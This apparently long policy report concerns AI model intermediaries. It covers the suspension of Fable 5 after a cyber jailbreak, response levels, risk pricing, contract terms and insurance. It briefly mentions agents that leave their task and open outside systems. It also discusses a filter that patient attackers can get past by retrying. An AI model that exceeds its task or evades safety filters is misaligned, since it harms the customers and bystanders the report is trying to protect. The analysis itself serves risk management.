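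Anthropic said its later tests supported this. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's tests are the more specific evidence, but Anthropic ran them on its own product while trying to get it back on sale.

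Unnamed sources also told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was right, the case for moving fast was much stronger than it appears from the public record.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so a fix was possible within about two weeks, though not within 90 minutes. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). But Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that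 it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials, so other companies can't tell what would have been enough.

### How the order worked

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that a transaction needs a license. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

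The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Giving the technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own office therefore counted as an export to Canada.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the release of technology, and that a customer who sends a prompt sees only the answer, never the model's weights or code. Commerce had treated cloud computing as outside these rules, but it could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds the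 legal framework plausible on its face. A former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover online access.

A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The November rule on remote computing doesn't settle whether an ordinary prompt is an export. Another letter like Lutnick's is still possible, and a platform should plan for one.

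The letter went to Anthropic, and AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to. Amazon could hardly have refused, because it serves Claude under an agreement with Anthropic, and American export rules generally forbid a company to go ahead with a transaction it knows will break them.

### Why nobody could check nationality

In principle, American citizens could have kept using Fable, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It said that "hundreds of millions" of people had access. Checking even 200 million people in 90 minutes would have meant checking about 37,000 a second.

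More time would not have solved every problem with checking who was allowed to use the model. An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from, so it can't distinguish a British engineer in Chicago from an American one. A passport check would also have wrongly excluded some people, such as an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States, who was allowed to use the model.

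Intermediaries make the check harder still. Suppose our insurer's 200 employees use a claims assistant that sends every request to Bedrock with one key. Amazon knows which company sent a request but not which employee typed it, and Anthropic may know neither. The insurer would have to run the check on every employee and contractor, then block some of them inside its own software. A routing service would have to pass that requirement on to thousands of customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that automated tools raise the same problem because they can send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone choosing to.

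A short list of approved organizations is much easier to manage, and Mythos came back on 26 June with access limited to such a list. This approach suits a restricted cyber model better than one that much of the public uses.

### Choices open to an intermediary

Telling the developer is nearly always right, because the developer can usually fix the model on every platform at once. When Amazon reported the flaw to Anthropic, customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft stood to benefit too. But the developer has a commercial reason to judge a flaw minor. A platform can guard against this by repeating its own tests on other models and agreeing on a date for the developer's reply.

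Telling the government makes sense when outsiders could suffer serious harm. Officials may know about attacks that neither the platform nor the developer can see, and can compare models from rival developers. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about all frontier models, a concern that only a government could have acted on. But an official who hears about a flaw by phone may react before anyone has checked how serious it is. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem. A platform can reduce this risk by sending the same written report to the developer and the government on the same day.

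Amazon's fees on Fable and its stake in Anthropic, which GeekWire put at $13 billion at the time, were reasons to keep quiet about the flaw. But Amazon also had reasons to report it. *Investor and Informant*, by aicentral, points out that the order didn't affect the competing models on Bedrock, and Amazon has government customers whose goodwill is valuable. The investment makes a plot against a rival less likely, but customers shouldn't have to guess at motives. As with the decision to list a model, investment and sales staff should have no part in deciding whether to report a flaw, and the platform should disclose its interests in the report.

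The outcome may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Platforms might also stop testing the models they sell, since a finding that leads to a worldwide shutdown costs them revenue and annoys their customers.

Warning customers about the flaw would have done little to stop its misuse, since the likely victims were other people. But a notice on Thursday night that Fable might become unavailable would have given customers most of a day to test another model, without revealing how the jailbreak worked. Amazon may not have known enough to send one. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected the controls.

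Restricting one feature keeps the rest of the service running. It is difficult when the dangerous request resembles ordinary work, and by Anthropic's account this jailbreak essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging. Nor does a 99% success rate stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

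1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic says the few answers that get through the filter aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A platform that relies on such a filter should still watch for accounts that keep trying to bypass it.

Suspending a model stops the harm most completely, but it also hurts honest customers the most. A British member of parliament said that hospitals had been using Fable, and CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computers against attack. Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends on what attackers could do without the model, so the shutdown's justification depended on whether weaker models could write the same exploit. If a platform has 400 business customers that each lose $2,000 a day without the model, an 18-day suspension costs them $14.4 million. If the flaw raises the chance of a $500 million attack during that time from 1% to 1.1%, suspension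 prevents $500,000 in expected losses. If it raises the chance from 1% to 6%, suspension prevents $25 million.

If only one platform suspends a model, the suspension achieves less than these figures suggest, because an attacker can buy the same model elsewhere. A platform has the most reason to act alone when the fault is in its own filters or an attack is coming through its accounts.

### Recall and incident-reporting rules

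The law on recalls and incident reports seldom covers an intermediary that only hosts or resells a model.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Does it bind an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, distributors' duties | A high-risk system that breaks the rules; a report to the authorities if it also endangers people | Immediate report; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes for high-risk systems, no for bare models |
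| US Consumer Product Safety Act | A consumer product whose defect could create a substantial hazard | Normally 24 hours after learning of it | Yes, including retailers, but probably not for a hosted model sold to businesses |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | No, only the model's provider |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only for frontier models it develops itself |
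| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | Only for frontier models it develops itself |
| EU NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity | A significant incident affecting its services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Yes for cloud platforms and some managed-service firms |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data it handles for a customer | Tell the customer without undue delay | Yes |

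The rules that bind a cloud platform mostly concern its own security and its customers' data. If a thief used a jailbreak to make the insurer's agent send out claim files, Amazon might have to report the theft. It would probably not have to report a jailbreak that its own researchers found in a test before anyone was harmed. Amazon's reports to Anthropic and the government therefore look voluntary, unless a contract required them.

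Ordinary product law requires more of sellers. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for other merchants, and so had recall duties for those goods. Amazon challenged the decision in court. Extending the idea to models would require hosts to report faults they knew about, which the AI Act does not require.

Recalling a hosted model also differs from recalling a car. Many owners never bring a recalled car in, but those who do can usually keep driving until the appointment. A platform can withdraw a hosted model from every customer within minutes. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promised under its ordinary terms not to retire Fable before 9 June 2027 and to allow a "legacy period" of at least six months, but customers lost it three days after the launch. A recall rule for models should therefore require some plan for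 continuity. Rasser (2026) makes a related complaint in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that the government has no proportionate remedies to use when it finds a problem.

### Judging how serious a flaw is

A common scale would help. Anthropic is working on one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has published an early draft. The draft has five levels, from 0 to 4. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total determines the level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is level 0 regardless of its other scores.

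Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would get a high rating, but the same finding today would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The comparison with existing tools is sensible for deciding whether to suspend one model, but it has a weakness. If five models can all help with the same attack, each scores 0 because of the other four, and no developer has to act. It also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since the company says that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing special. And it doesn't cover faults such as invented policy clauses or an agent that opens systems outside its task. An intermediary needs a broader test with fewer steps, along these lines:

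| Level | Test | First response | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives an attacker nothing new, and any harm is minor | Report to the developer | Engineer on duty | Five working days |
| Moderate | Real harm, but narrow, or customers can prevent it | Report to the developer and exposed customers; restrict the feature if necessary | Head of security | 24 hours |
| High | Serious harm is plausible and the problem is easy to repeat | Report to the developer and authorities; restrict the model and prepare a fallback | Senior manager with no stake in its sales | Four hours |
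| Critical | Serious harm has begun, or only suspension can prevent it | Suspend, then notify everyone | Engineer on duty, with a senior manager's review | One hour |

These deadlines are suggestions, and any shorter legal deadline replaces them. Amazon's finding would rate low under Anthropic's account of the facts and high under Sacks's. Running the same prompts on two or three weaker models could settle much of that disagreement in an afternoon. Until then, the platform should use the higher level for its reports but wait for the results before suspending anything, unless an attack is under way.

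### From first report to restored access

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the exact prompts and answers, the model version, the filter settings and the number of attempts, including the failures. Stop automatic deletion of the relevant logs, which on Bedrock would otherwise remove Fable traffic within about 30 days. Keep the jailbreak itself where few employees can open it. Record who told whom, and when, since much of the June dispute was about exactly that.

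2. **Decide, and write down why.** The person named in the table compares the harm from acting with the harm from waiting. If that person can't be reached by the deadline, a deputy decides.

3. **Send the notices.** The developer and any authority get the full written report. Customers get less detail, and learn of an attackable flaw in stages. If the model is going offline, they need to know when, which models still work, what happens to jobs in progress, and when the next update will come. AWS's notice of 12 June gave the reason and the scope and named Opus 4.8 as unaffected, but offered no estimate of how long the suspension would last. Perhaps nobody could have given one.

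4. **Switch to a fallback that somebody has tested.** Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find every tool that calls the suspended model, including through aliases and automatic routing, and to check the substitute against their own policies and promises. The insurer could keep 200 old claim files with known answers and try them on a second model each month. If its usual model gets 97% right and the substitute 93%, then at 1,000 files a day the switch adds 40 errors daily, or 720 over 18 days. The insurer would need extra reviewers, or would have to let the hardest files wait. At least one fallback should come from another developer in case the next order covers a company's whole range.

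5. **Restore access in steps.** Someone who didn't build the fix should confirm that the original technique fails, try variations on it, and measure how much honest work the fix now blocks. The platform should also search its logs for anyone who used the flaw earlier. It can then readmit a small group, watch for a few days, and open the model to everyone. If the government ordered the suspension, its written permission comes first.

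When a suspended model returns, customers also need to know what has changed. Fable now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and at first these included some routine coding and debugging. An insurer whose programmers went back to Fable on 1 July was getting some answers from a different model, and any test results from before the suspension no longer covered the whole service.

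## Pricing and sharing the risk

Testing, screening and monitoring make a model less likely to cause harm, but some risk remains, and someone has to pay for any losses. A buyer can't judge that risk from the model's price, because customers pay the same per token whatever they use the model for. The hospital group and the software firm from earlier would pay about the same for 800,000 similar agent runs, even though a failure at the hospital could injure a patient, while one at the software firm would waste an hour of an engineer's time.

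### Expected loss

The usual starting point for pricing a risk is its expected loss, which is the average cost per year over a very long time:

expected loss = annual probability × size of the loss.

If an accident or attack would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Two careful experts could disagree by this factor of 50 because they have no history of AI disasters on this scale to learn from. A mistake about the damage usually matters less. If the damage were $12 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected loss would rise by only a fifth.

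Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. The chance of a year without a disaster is 99.9% under the higher estimate and 99.998% under the lower one, so such a year barely helps distinguish them. Even a hundred such years in a row would have a 90% chance under the higher estimate.

A pricing team that can't choose between the estimates can weight them. If it gives the higher one a weight of only 10%, the expected loss is

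0.1 × $10 million + 0.9 × $200,000 = $1.18 million.

About 85% of that comes from the estimate the team thinks is probably wrong. A team that used only its best guess of 1 in 50,000 would charge about a sixth of what it should.

The platform could add the cost to the price of tokens. If it sold 10 trillion tokens of the model a year, the surcharge would be $1 per million tokens at the higher probability and 2 cents at the lower one. But under a flat surcharge, an insurer that only uses the model to summarise claim files would pay for risks created by customers who let agents act on live systems.

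### One flaw, many customers

Expected loss also leaves out how losses cluster. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a platform has 10,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected total is

10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million.

If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will have one, and the total won't stray far from $100 million. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically varies, is

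$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million.

Now suppose that a single flaw causes all the losses, so that either every customer loses $1 million or none does. The expected total is still $100 million, but the standard deviation is

$10 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 billion.

In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the bill is $10 billion.

An insurer could cover the independent losses with about $130 million, which is three standard deviations above the average total loss. If its investors wanted an 8% return on the extra $30 million, each customer would pay about $10,200 a year, hardly more than the expected loss of $10,000. To cover the shared flaw, the insurer would need the full $10 billion. At the same rate of return, each customer would have to pay about $89,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which almost nobody would do.

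Real losses fall somewhere between these extremes, but a small amount of correlation goes a long way. With *n* customers, a probability of loss *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between any two customers' losses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always happen together), the standard deviation is

$1 million × √(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

If *ρ* is only 0.01, this comes to about $100 million, ten times the figure for independent losses. A correlation that small would be hard to notice between any two customers.

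A fault in a hosted model can affect thousands of customers at once because they all use the same copy of the software and get updates at the same time. In Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, the lawyer Luke Scanlon argues for stronger liability terms partly because an AI failure could be systemic rather than isolated. A cloud platform spreads its risk a little by selling models from several developers, which a reseller that sells only Claude can't do, though some attacks work on more than one developer's models.

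### Why the market misprices the risk

Even if everyone could do these calculations, they wouldn't all have the same facts. Suppose a platform offers ten models that look equally safe. Five have an expected loss of $10,000 a year for each customer, and five have a hidden fault that raises it to $50,000. The developers know which are which. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge the average, $30,000. Customers of the safe models then pay three times what their risk justifies, so many of them drop their insurance. The insurer is left mostly with customers of the faulty models and has to raise its price towards $50,000. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

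A developer whose model is safe can escape this by proving it, for example by letting an outside laboratory test the model and publish the results. That is harder for AI than for cars because a fault may appear only in one kind of task. Insurance law also puts some pressure on sellers. In Britain, for example, a business that buys insurance must disclose what it knows about the risk, and the insurer can reduce or refuse payment if the business hid something important. A platform that knew about the invented policy clauses and didn't disclose them could have its claim refused.

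The buyer and seller also have little reason to consider losses that fall on other people. The policyholder who had the heart attack had no part in negotiating the price of Claude. If the insurer saves $200,000 a year by dropping human checks, and this raises the expected harm to policyholders by $500,000, the deal still looks good to everyone who signed it. Liability law is supposed to correct this by making the buyer and seller pay for the harm.

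That correction is weaker for a firm without much money. Suppose a reseller with $2 million in assets supplies a hospital, and each year the hospital faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury costing $50 million. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the reseller can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected cost is only $2,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $5,000 a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk.

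Frequent updates make past losses a poor guide to future ones. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with newer versions twice in under six months. An insurer that tested Fable in June and sold a one-year policy could soon be covering a model it had never examined. The insurer could require customers to report each change of model and then test the new version. But by the time it had enough claims to judge one version, most customers would probably be using another.

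The platform's fee adds a conflict of interest. Platforms keep a percentage of each sale (for Claude, apparently between a sixth and a third), so they earn more when customers use more tokens, whether or not the use is safe. Agents that work overnight use far more tokens than a person asking questions. Suppose a customer plans to spend $1 million a year on agents, and the platform's fee is 25%. If a careful sales engineer persuades the customer to start with one department for $200,000, the platform's income falls from $250,000 to $50,000. That advice mostly benefits the customer and people the agents might have harmed.

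A developer could hold back part of the platform's fee for a year and pay it only if the platform had forwarded safety notices and reported the faults it found. But the developer also gains from heavy use, because it keeps the rest of the sale price, so it may not push for this arrangement unless an insurer or regulator does.

### What the contracts cover

The standard contracts put most of the remaining risk on customers. In its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, AWS (2026) provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty on third-party content. Its separate service terms class other companies' models on Bedrock as third-party content, and that clause was still there in October, according to *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record from the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas. The customer agreement also limits AWS's total liability to what the customer paid for the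 service at fault in the previous 12 months, and AWS isn't liable for lost profits or indirect losses.

Each developer's terms also apply. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic" and reproduces an August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms. AWS itself sells the French developer Mistral's models, but customers must accept extra terms that limit what Mistral owes them. On Foundry, Microsoft adds terms for individual models such as Meta's Llama and the German company Black Forest Labs' image generators.

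| Terms | Cap on the supplier's liability | Third-party claims the supplier covers | Third-party claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, customer agreement | 12 months' payments for the service at fault | Intellectual property | Any claim over the customer's use of AWS |
| Anthropic, for Claude on Bedrock | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Claims related to the customer's inputs or to prohibited use |
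| Mistral, on Bedrock | Four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower | Intellectual property | Claims caused by a breach of the terms, the customer's application or its changes to the model |
| Meta, on Foundry | Not in the extra terms | None in the extra terms | Any claim over the customer's use or distribution of Llama |
| Black Forest Labs, on Foundry | Not in the extra terms | None in the extra terms | A long list, including any claim over the model's output and any claim by the customer's own users |

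The caps for AWS, Anthropic and Mistral don't apply to their indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims. So if a novelist sues the insurer because Claude copied her book, Anthropic has to defend the case and pay the judgment, however large, unless an exception applies. But the indemnity doesn't apply if a false answer from Claude injures a policyholder.

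AWS makes a similar copyright promise for its own AI services. In August 2026 it extended the promise to three more services, all Amazon products, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Google announced a similar promise for its own generative AI services in October 2023. Buyers of Claude on Google Cloud should check which company's indemnity, if any, covers the model.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes an obligation to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over output. Customers of Microsoft's configurable services qualify only if they already have the required safeguards in place. Microsoft extends the commitment to Claude when it runs inside covered products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but excludes early access previews.

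Microsoft's copyright commitment may not cover customers who deploy Claude directly on Foundry. Sridhar M (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explained that Microsoft resells Anthropic's models through Azure Marketplace, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* tells customers to accept the marketplace's terms before their first deployment. Coverage can also change with little notice. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, reported that Microsoft's June terms dropped the copyright commitment from Copilot Studio without an announcement, while Microsoft's page on Anthropic still listed that product as covered. The same update applied Microsoft's code of conduct to every model on Foundry, including other companies' models.

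Other clauses deal with risks from earlier sections:

- **Suspensions.** Anthropic accepts no liability for losses when it suspends its service under the terms, and AWS excludes liability for services being unavailable. A business that lost $2,000 a day during Fable's 18-day shutdown would normally have had to bear the whole $36,000.
- **Dangerous uses.** AWS's AI services aren't intended for critical systems whose failure could cause death or serious injury, or to make clinical decisions by themselves. The customer is responsible for any liability from such uses, so the hospital group would bear the risk of letting an agent update medication lists.
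- **Advice.** If AWS's consultants recommend an AI tool, the customer is still solely responsible for testing it. This leaves AWS with little contractual reason to recommend a suitable model.
- **Unknown claims.** Customers of Black Forest Labs on Foundry release the company from all claims related to its models' output, "known or unknown, asserted or unasserted". They also waive a California law that normally preserves claims a person doesn't know about when signing a release.

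The last of these is the most troubling when a developer knows of a fault and has not disclosed it, because the customer could give up its claims over that fault without knowing about it. A court might refuse to enforce the release if the developer had hidden the fault deliberately, but the customer would have to go to court to find out.

There is a reasonable case for covering only intellectual property claims. The developer chose the training data, so it can judge the risk of a copyright claim better than any customer can. It knows much less about whether a hospital will act on a wrong answer. The argument is weaker for a fault the developer has already found in its own tests, because the developer then knows more about the risk than the customer does.

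### Following a $10 million loss

Suppose the insurer spends $400,000 a year on Claude through Bedrock, and a court awards the policyholder $10 million for her heart attack. She didn't sign any of these contracts, so the caps don't limit what she can claim, though they affect who pays in the end.

If the insurer pays her, it will look for someone to share the cost. It can't use Anthropic's indemnity, because her claim isn't about intellectual property. Anthropic's terms also make the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review Claude's answers. Even if the insurer proved that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could recover at most $400,000, or 4% of the award. Anthropic would also argue that money the insurer paid to someone else is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes, so the insurer might recover nothing.

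AWS would point out that it doesn't sell Claude and gives no warranty on it. Its service terms require customers to resolve disputes with a third-party seller directly and to hold AWS harmless. Those requirements appear in a paragraph about invoices, so the insurer could argue that they don't cover injuries. But even if that argument succeeded, the cap in AWS's main agreement would limit the insurer to another $400,000 at most.

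If the policyholder sues AWS instead, the insurer may be worse off. It has promised to defend AWS against third-party claims over its use of AWS's services and to cover AWS's losses, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. AWS could therefore seek $10 million plus its legal fees from the insurer. Many American courts read such promises narrowly when the protected firm was careless, so AWS would have a weaker claim to reimbursement if it had ignored complaints about invented clauses.

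She could also sue Anthropic. The insurer must indemnify Anthropic for any claim "related to" the insurer's inputs, and the claim file was an input. The insurer would reply that the false clause came from Claude and wasn't in the file. The indemnity is probably meant for cases where customers upload stolen or illegal material, but its wording is broad enough for Anthropic to argue that it applies here.

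Gardner and Rubin, in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, warn start-ups that broad indemnities can turn an AI seller into an insurer of whatever its customers do. Under AWS's agreement, the customer instead comes close to insuring the platform.

A reseller's promises to its customers can conflict with its suppliers' terms. Some firms avoid this by passing those terms on to customers. For example, software company Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) makes the Bedrock models in its products subject to AWS's service terms and the model developers' terms. A customer therefore has to read at least three companies' documents to learn what it has agreed to.

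Suppose the Dublin reseller is more generous and accepts liability of up to €500,000 to each of its 40 customers. If one flaw hits them all, it could owe

40 × €500,000 = €20 million.

If a reseller paid €1.5 million for the model in the past year and its supplier caps liability at 12 months' fees, the reseller can recover at most €1.5 million from the supplier. The reseller's own liability cap may look manageable for one customer but could bankrupt it if every customer claims at once.

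Lawyers at Pinsent Masons advise financial firms to ask suppliers about their terms with model developers, and they expect some suppliers to offer a higher liability cap for AI losses. A bank may get a higher cap, but a small business that clicks to accept standard terms won't. The bank should still ask whether the supplier could pay if many customers claimed at once.

### What insurers cover and exclude

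Insurance could fill some of these gaps, but Gardner and Rubin point out that ordinary business policies weren't designed for the risks of AI. For years most policies didn't mention AI, so a company could argue that a general policy covering bodily injury also covered injuries caused by a chatbot.

American insurers have begun to close off that argument. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate policies for products and completed work. Because the exclusions are optional, two companies with similar-looking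 policies may have very different cover.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 with what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability policy. The exclusion applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Read literally, it could rule out coverage for a claim against an accountant who used a chatbot to draft one email. AIG also filed AI exclusions with state regulators that year, but told the Financial Times that it had no plans at the time to use them.

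Insurers worry in large part about correlated losses. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the same newspaper that the industry could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Other insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system falls short of an agreed standard. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for legal claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy starts from an assessment of how well the tool works, so a model that has always made a certain number of mistakes may not trigger a payment until it makes more. Google Cloud also has an insurance program for its customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich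 Re. Since 2025 the program has explicitly covered some AI risks on Google's platform.

Whether the insurer is covered for the policyholder's $10 million claim depends on the wording of its own policies. Her heart attack is a bodily injury, so the insurer's general liability policy wouldn't cover it if that policy included CG 40 47. A professional liability policy might pay, because the insurer wrongly refused a claim in the course of its business, unless the policy had an exclusion like Berkley's. A policy for AI performance might pay if the invented clauses pushed Claude's error rate above the agreed level. The insurer should ask its broker about this example before it buys a policy.

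### Better ways to share the risk

Platforms could charge more for dangerous uses than for safe ones. They may not know whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000, but they can tell that an agent with a payments login is riskier than a model that only reads letters. A platform could add a charge when a customer connects an agent to a live system and reduce it if a person approves each payment. The charge would depend on the permissions granted, so a hospital group would pay no more than a software firm for the same harmless task.

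A platform that charges an extra fee for dangerous uses should spend it on insurance or put it into a fund for injured people. If the platform has passed its liability to customers and keeps the fee, it profits from those uses and nobody is better protected. The fee could also put useful services out of reach of small hospitals, so a platform should let customers lower it by taking precautions they can afford.

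**Mandatory insurance.** A law could require intermediaries to carry a minimum amount of insurance. This would correct the incentives of the reseller with $2 million in assets. If it had to insure the hospital's $50 million risk, its premium would reflect the expected harm of $50,000 a year, so it would have a reason to spend $5,000 on a precaution that removed the risk.

The requirement would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover. If most of them excluded AI, the requirement would amount to a ban on small resellers. A legislature could start with a modest minimum level of cover for firms that supply agents for dangerous uses, and exempt those that only sell text summaries.

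No ordinary policy would cover a $10 billion event. American nuclear operators have partly solved this problem. They buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Large developers and cloud platforms could make a similar commitment, which would give them a reason to watch one another's safety, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. The arrangement would be less reliable if the same flaw affected several firms at once, because those that owed money to the pool would also face claims of their own.

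**Shared loss data.** Intermediaries could report losses and near misses to a common database, along with the model version, the task and the permissions involved. This would help most with frequent, smaller failures. The Dublin reseller had only three reports of agents leaving their task, so the true rate was uncertain by a factor of about 14. If ten resellers with similar customers pooled their reports and found 30 events in 120,000 runs, they could estimate the rate at between about one in 5,900 and one in 2,800 runs, a factor of about two, and an insurer could use that range to set a price.

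Pooling reports can't establish the probability of a disaster that has never happened, though near misses might show which kinds of failure are becoming more common. Firms may also hold back reports that could be used against them in court. The database could hide contributors' names, but injured people should still be able to get the original records from the firm they are suing.

**Limits on shifting risk by contract.** The Future of Life Institute's model bill bans indemnities in a developer's favour, so Anthropic couldn't use the insurer's indemnity to avoid paying its share of the $10 million. The bill also voids terms that waive or limit claims arising under it. If Anthropic were 70% responsible and AWS had paid the whole award, Anthropic probably couldn't use a liability cap to avoid reimbursing AWS for Anthropic's $7 million share.

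The ban on indemnities protects customers only from indemnities that favour developers, and AWS's clause favours a platform. So the insurer might still have to reimburse AWS for everything it paid, including the share that the court had assigned to AWS. The insurer could argue that Amazon counts as a developer under the bill's loose definition, or that the clause unlawfully limits its right to make AWS contribute, but relying on either argument would be risky.

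Extending the ban to indemnities that favour intermediaries would be the simplest fix, but it may go too far. A customer who ignores a clear warning and lets an agent change medication lists unsupervised should sometimes have to cover the platform's losses, especially if the platform is small.

A narrower rule would stop suppliers from using a cap, release or indemnity to avoid paying for a fault they knew about and hadn't disclosed to the customer. AWS couldn't pass the $10 million bill to the insurer if it had received complaints about the invented clauses and kept quiet. But it could still rely on its contract if it had warned the insurer and the insurer had carried on without human checks. Platforms could therefore protect themselves at almost no cost by emailing customers about known faults.

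The rule should also cover faults a platform would have known about if it had read the complaints it received, because some platforms might otherwise try not to learn about faults. Large customers can ask for this clause in their next contract without waiting for a legislature, and a platform that refuses should be able to explain which known faults it wants the customer to pay for.
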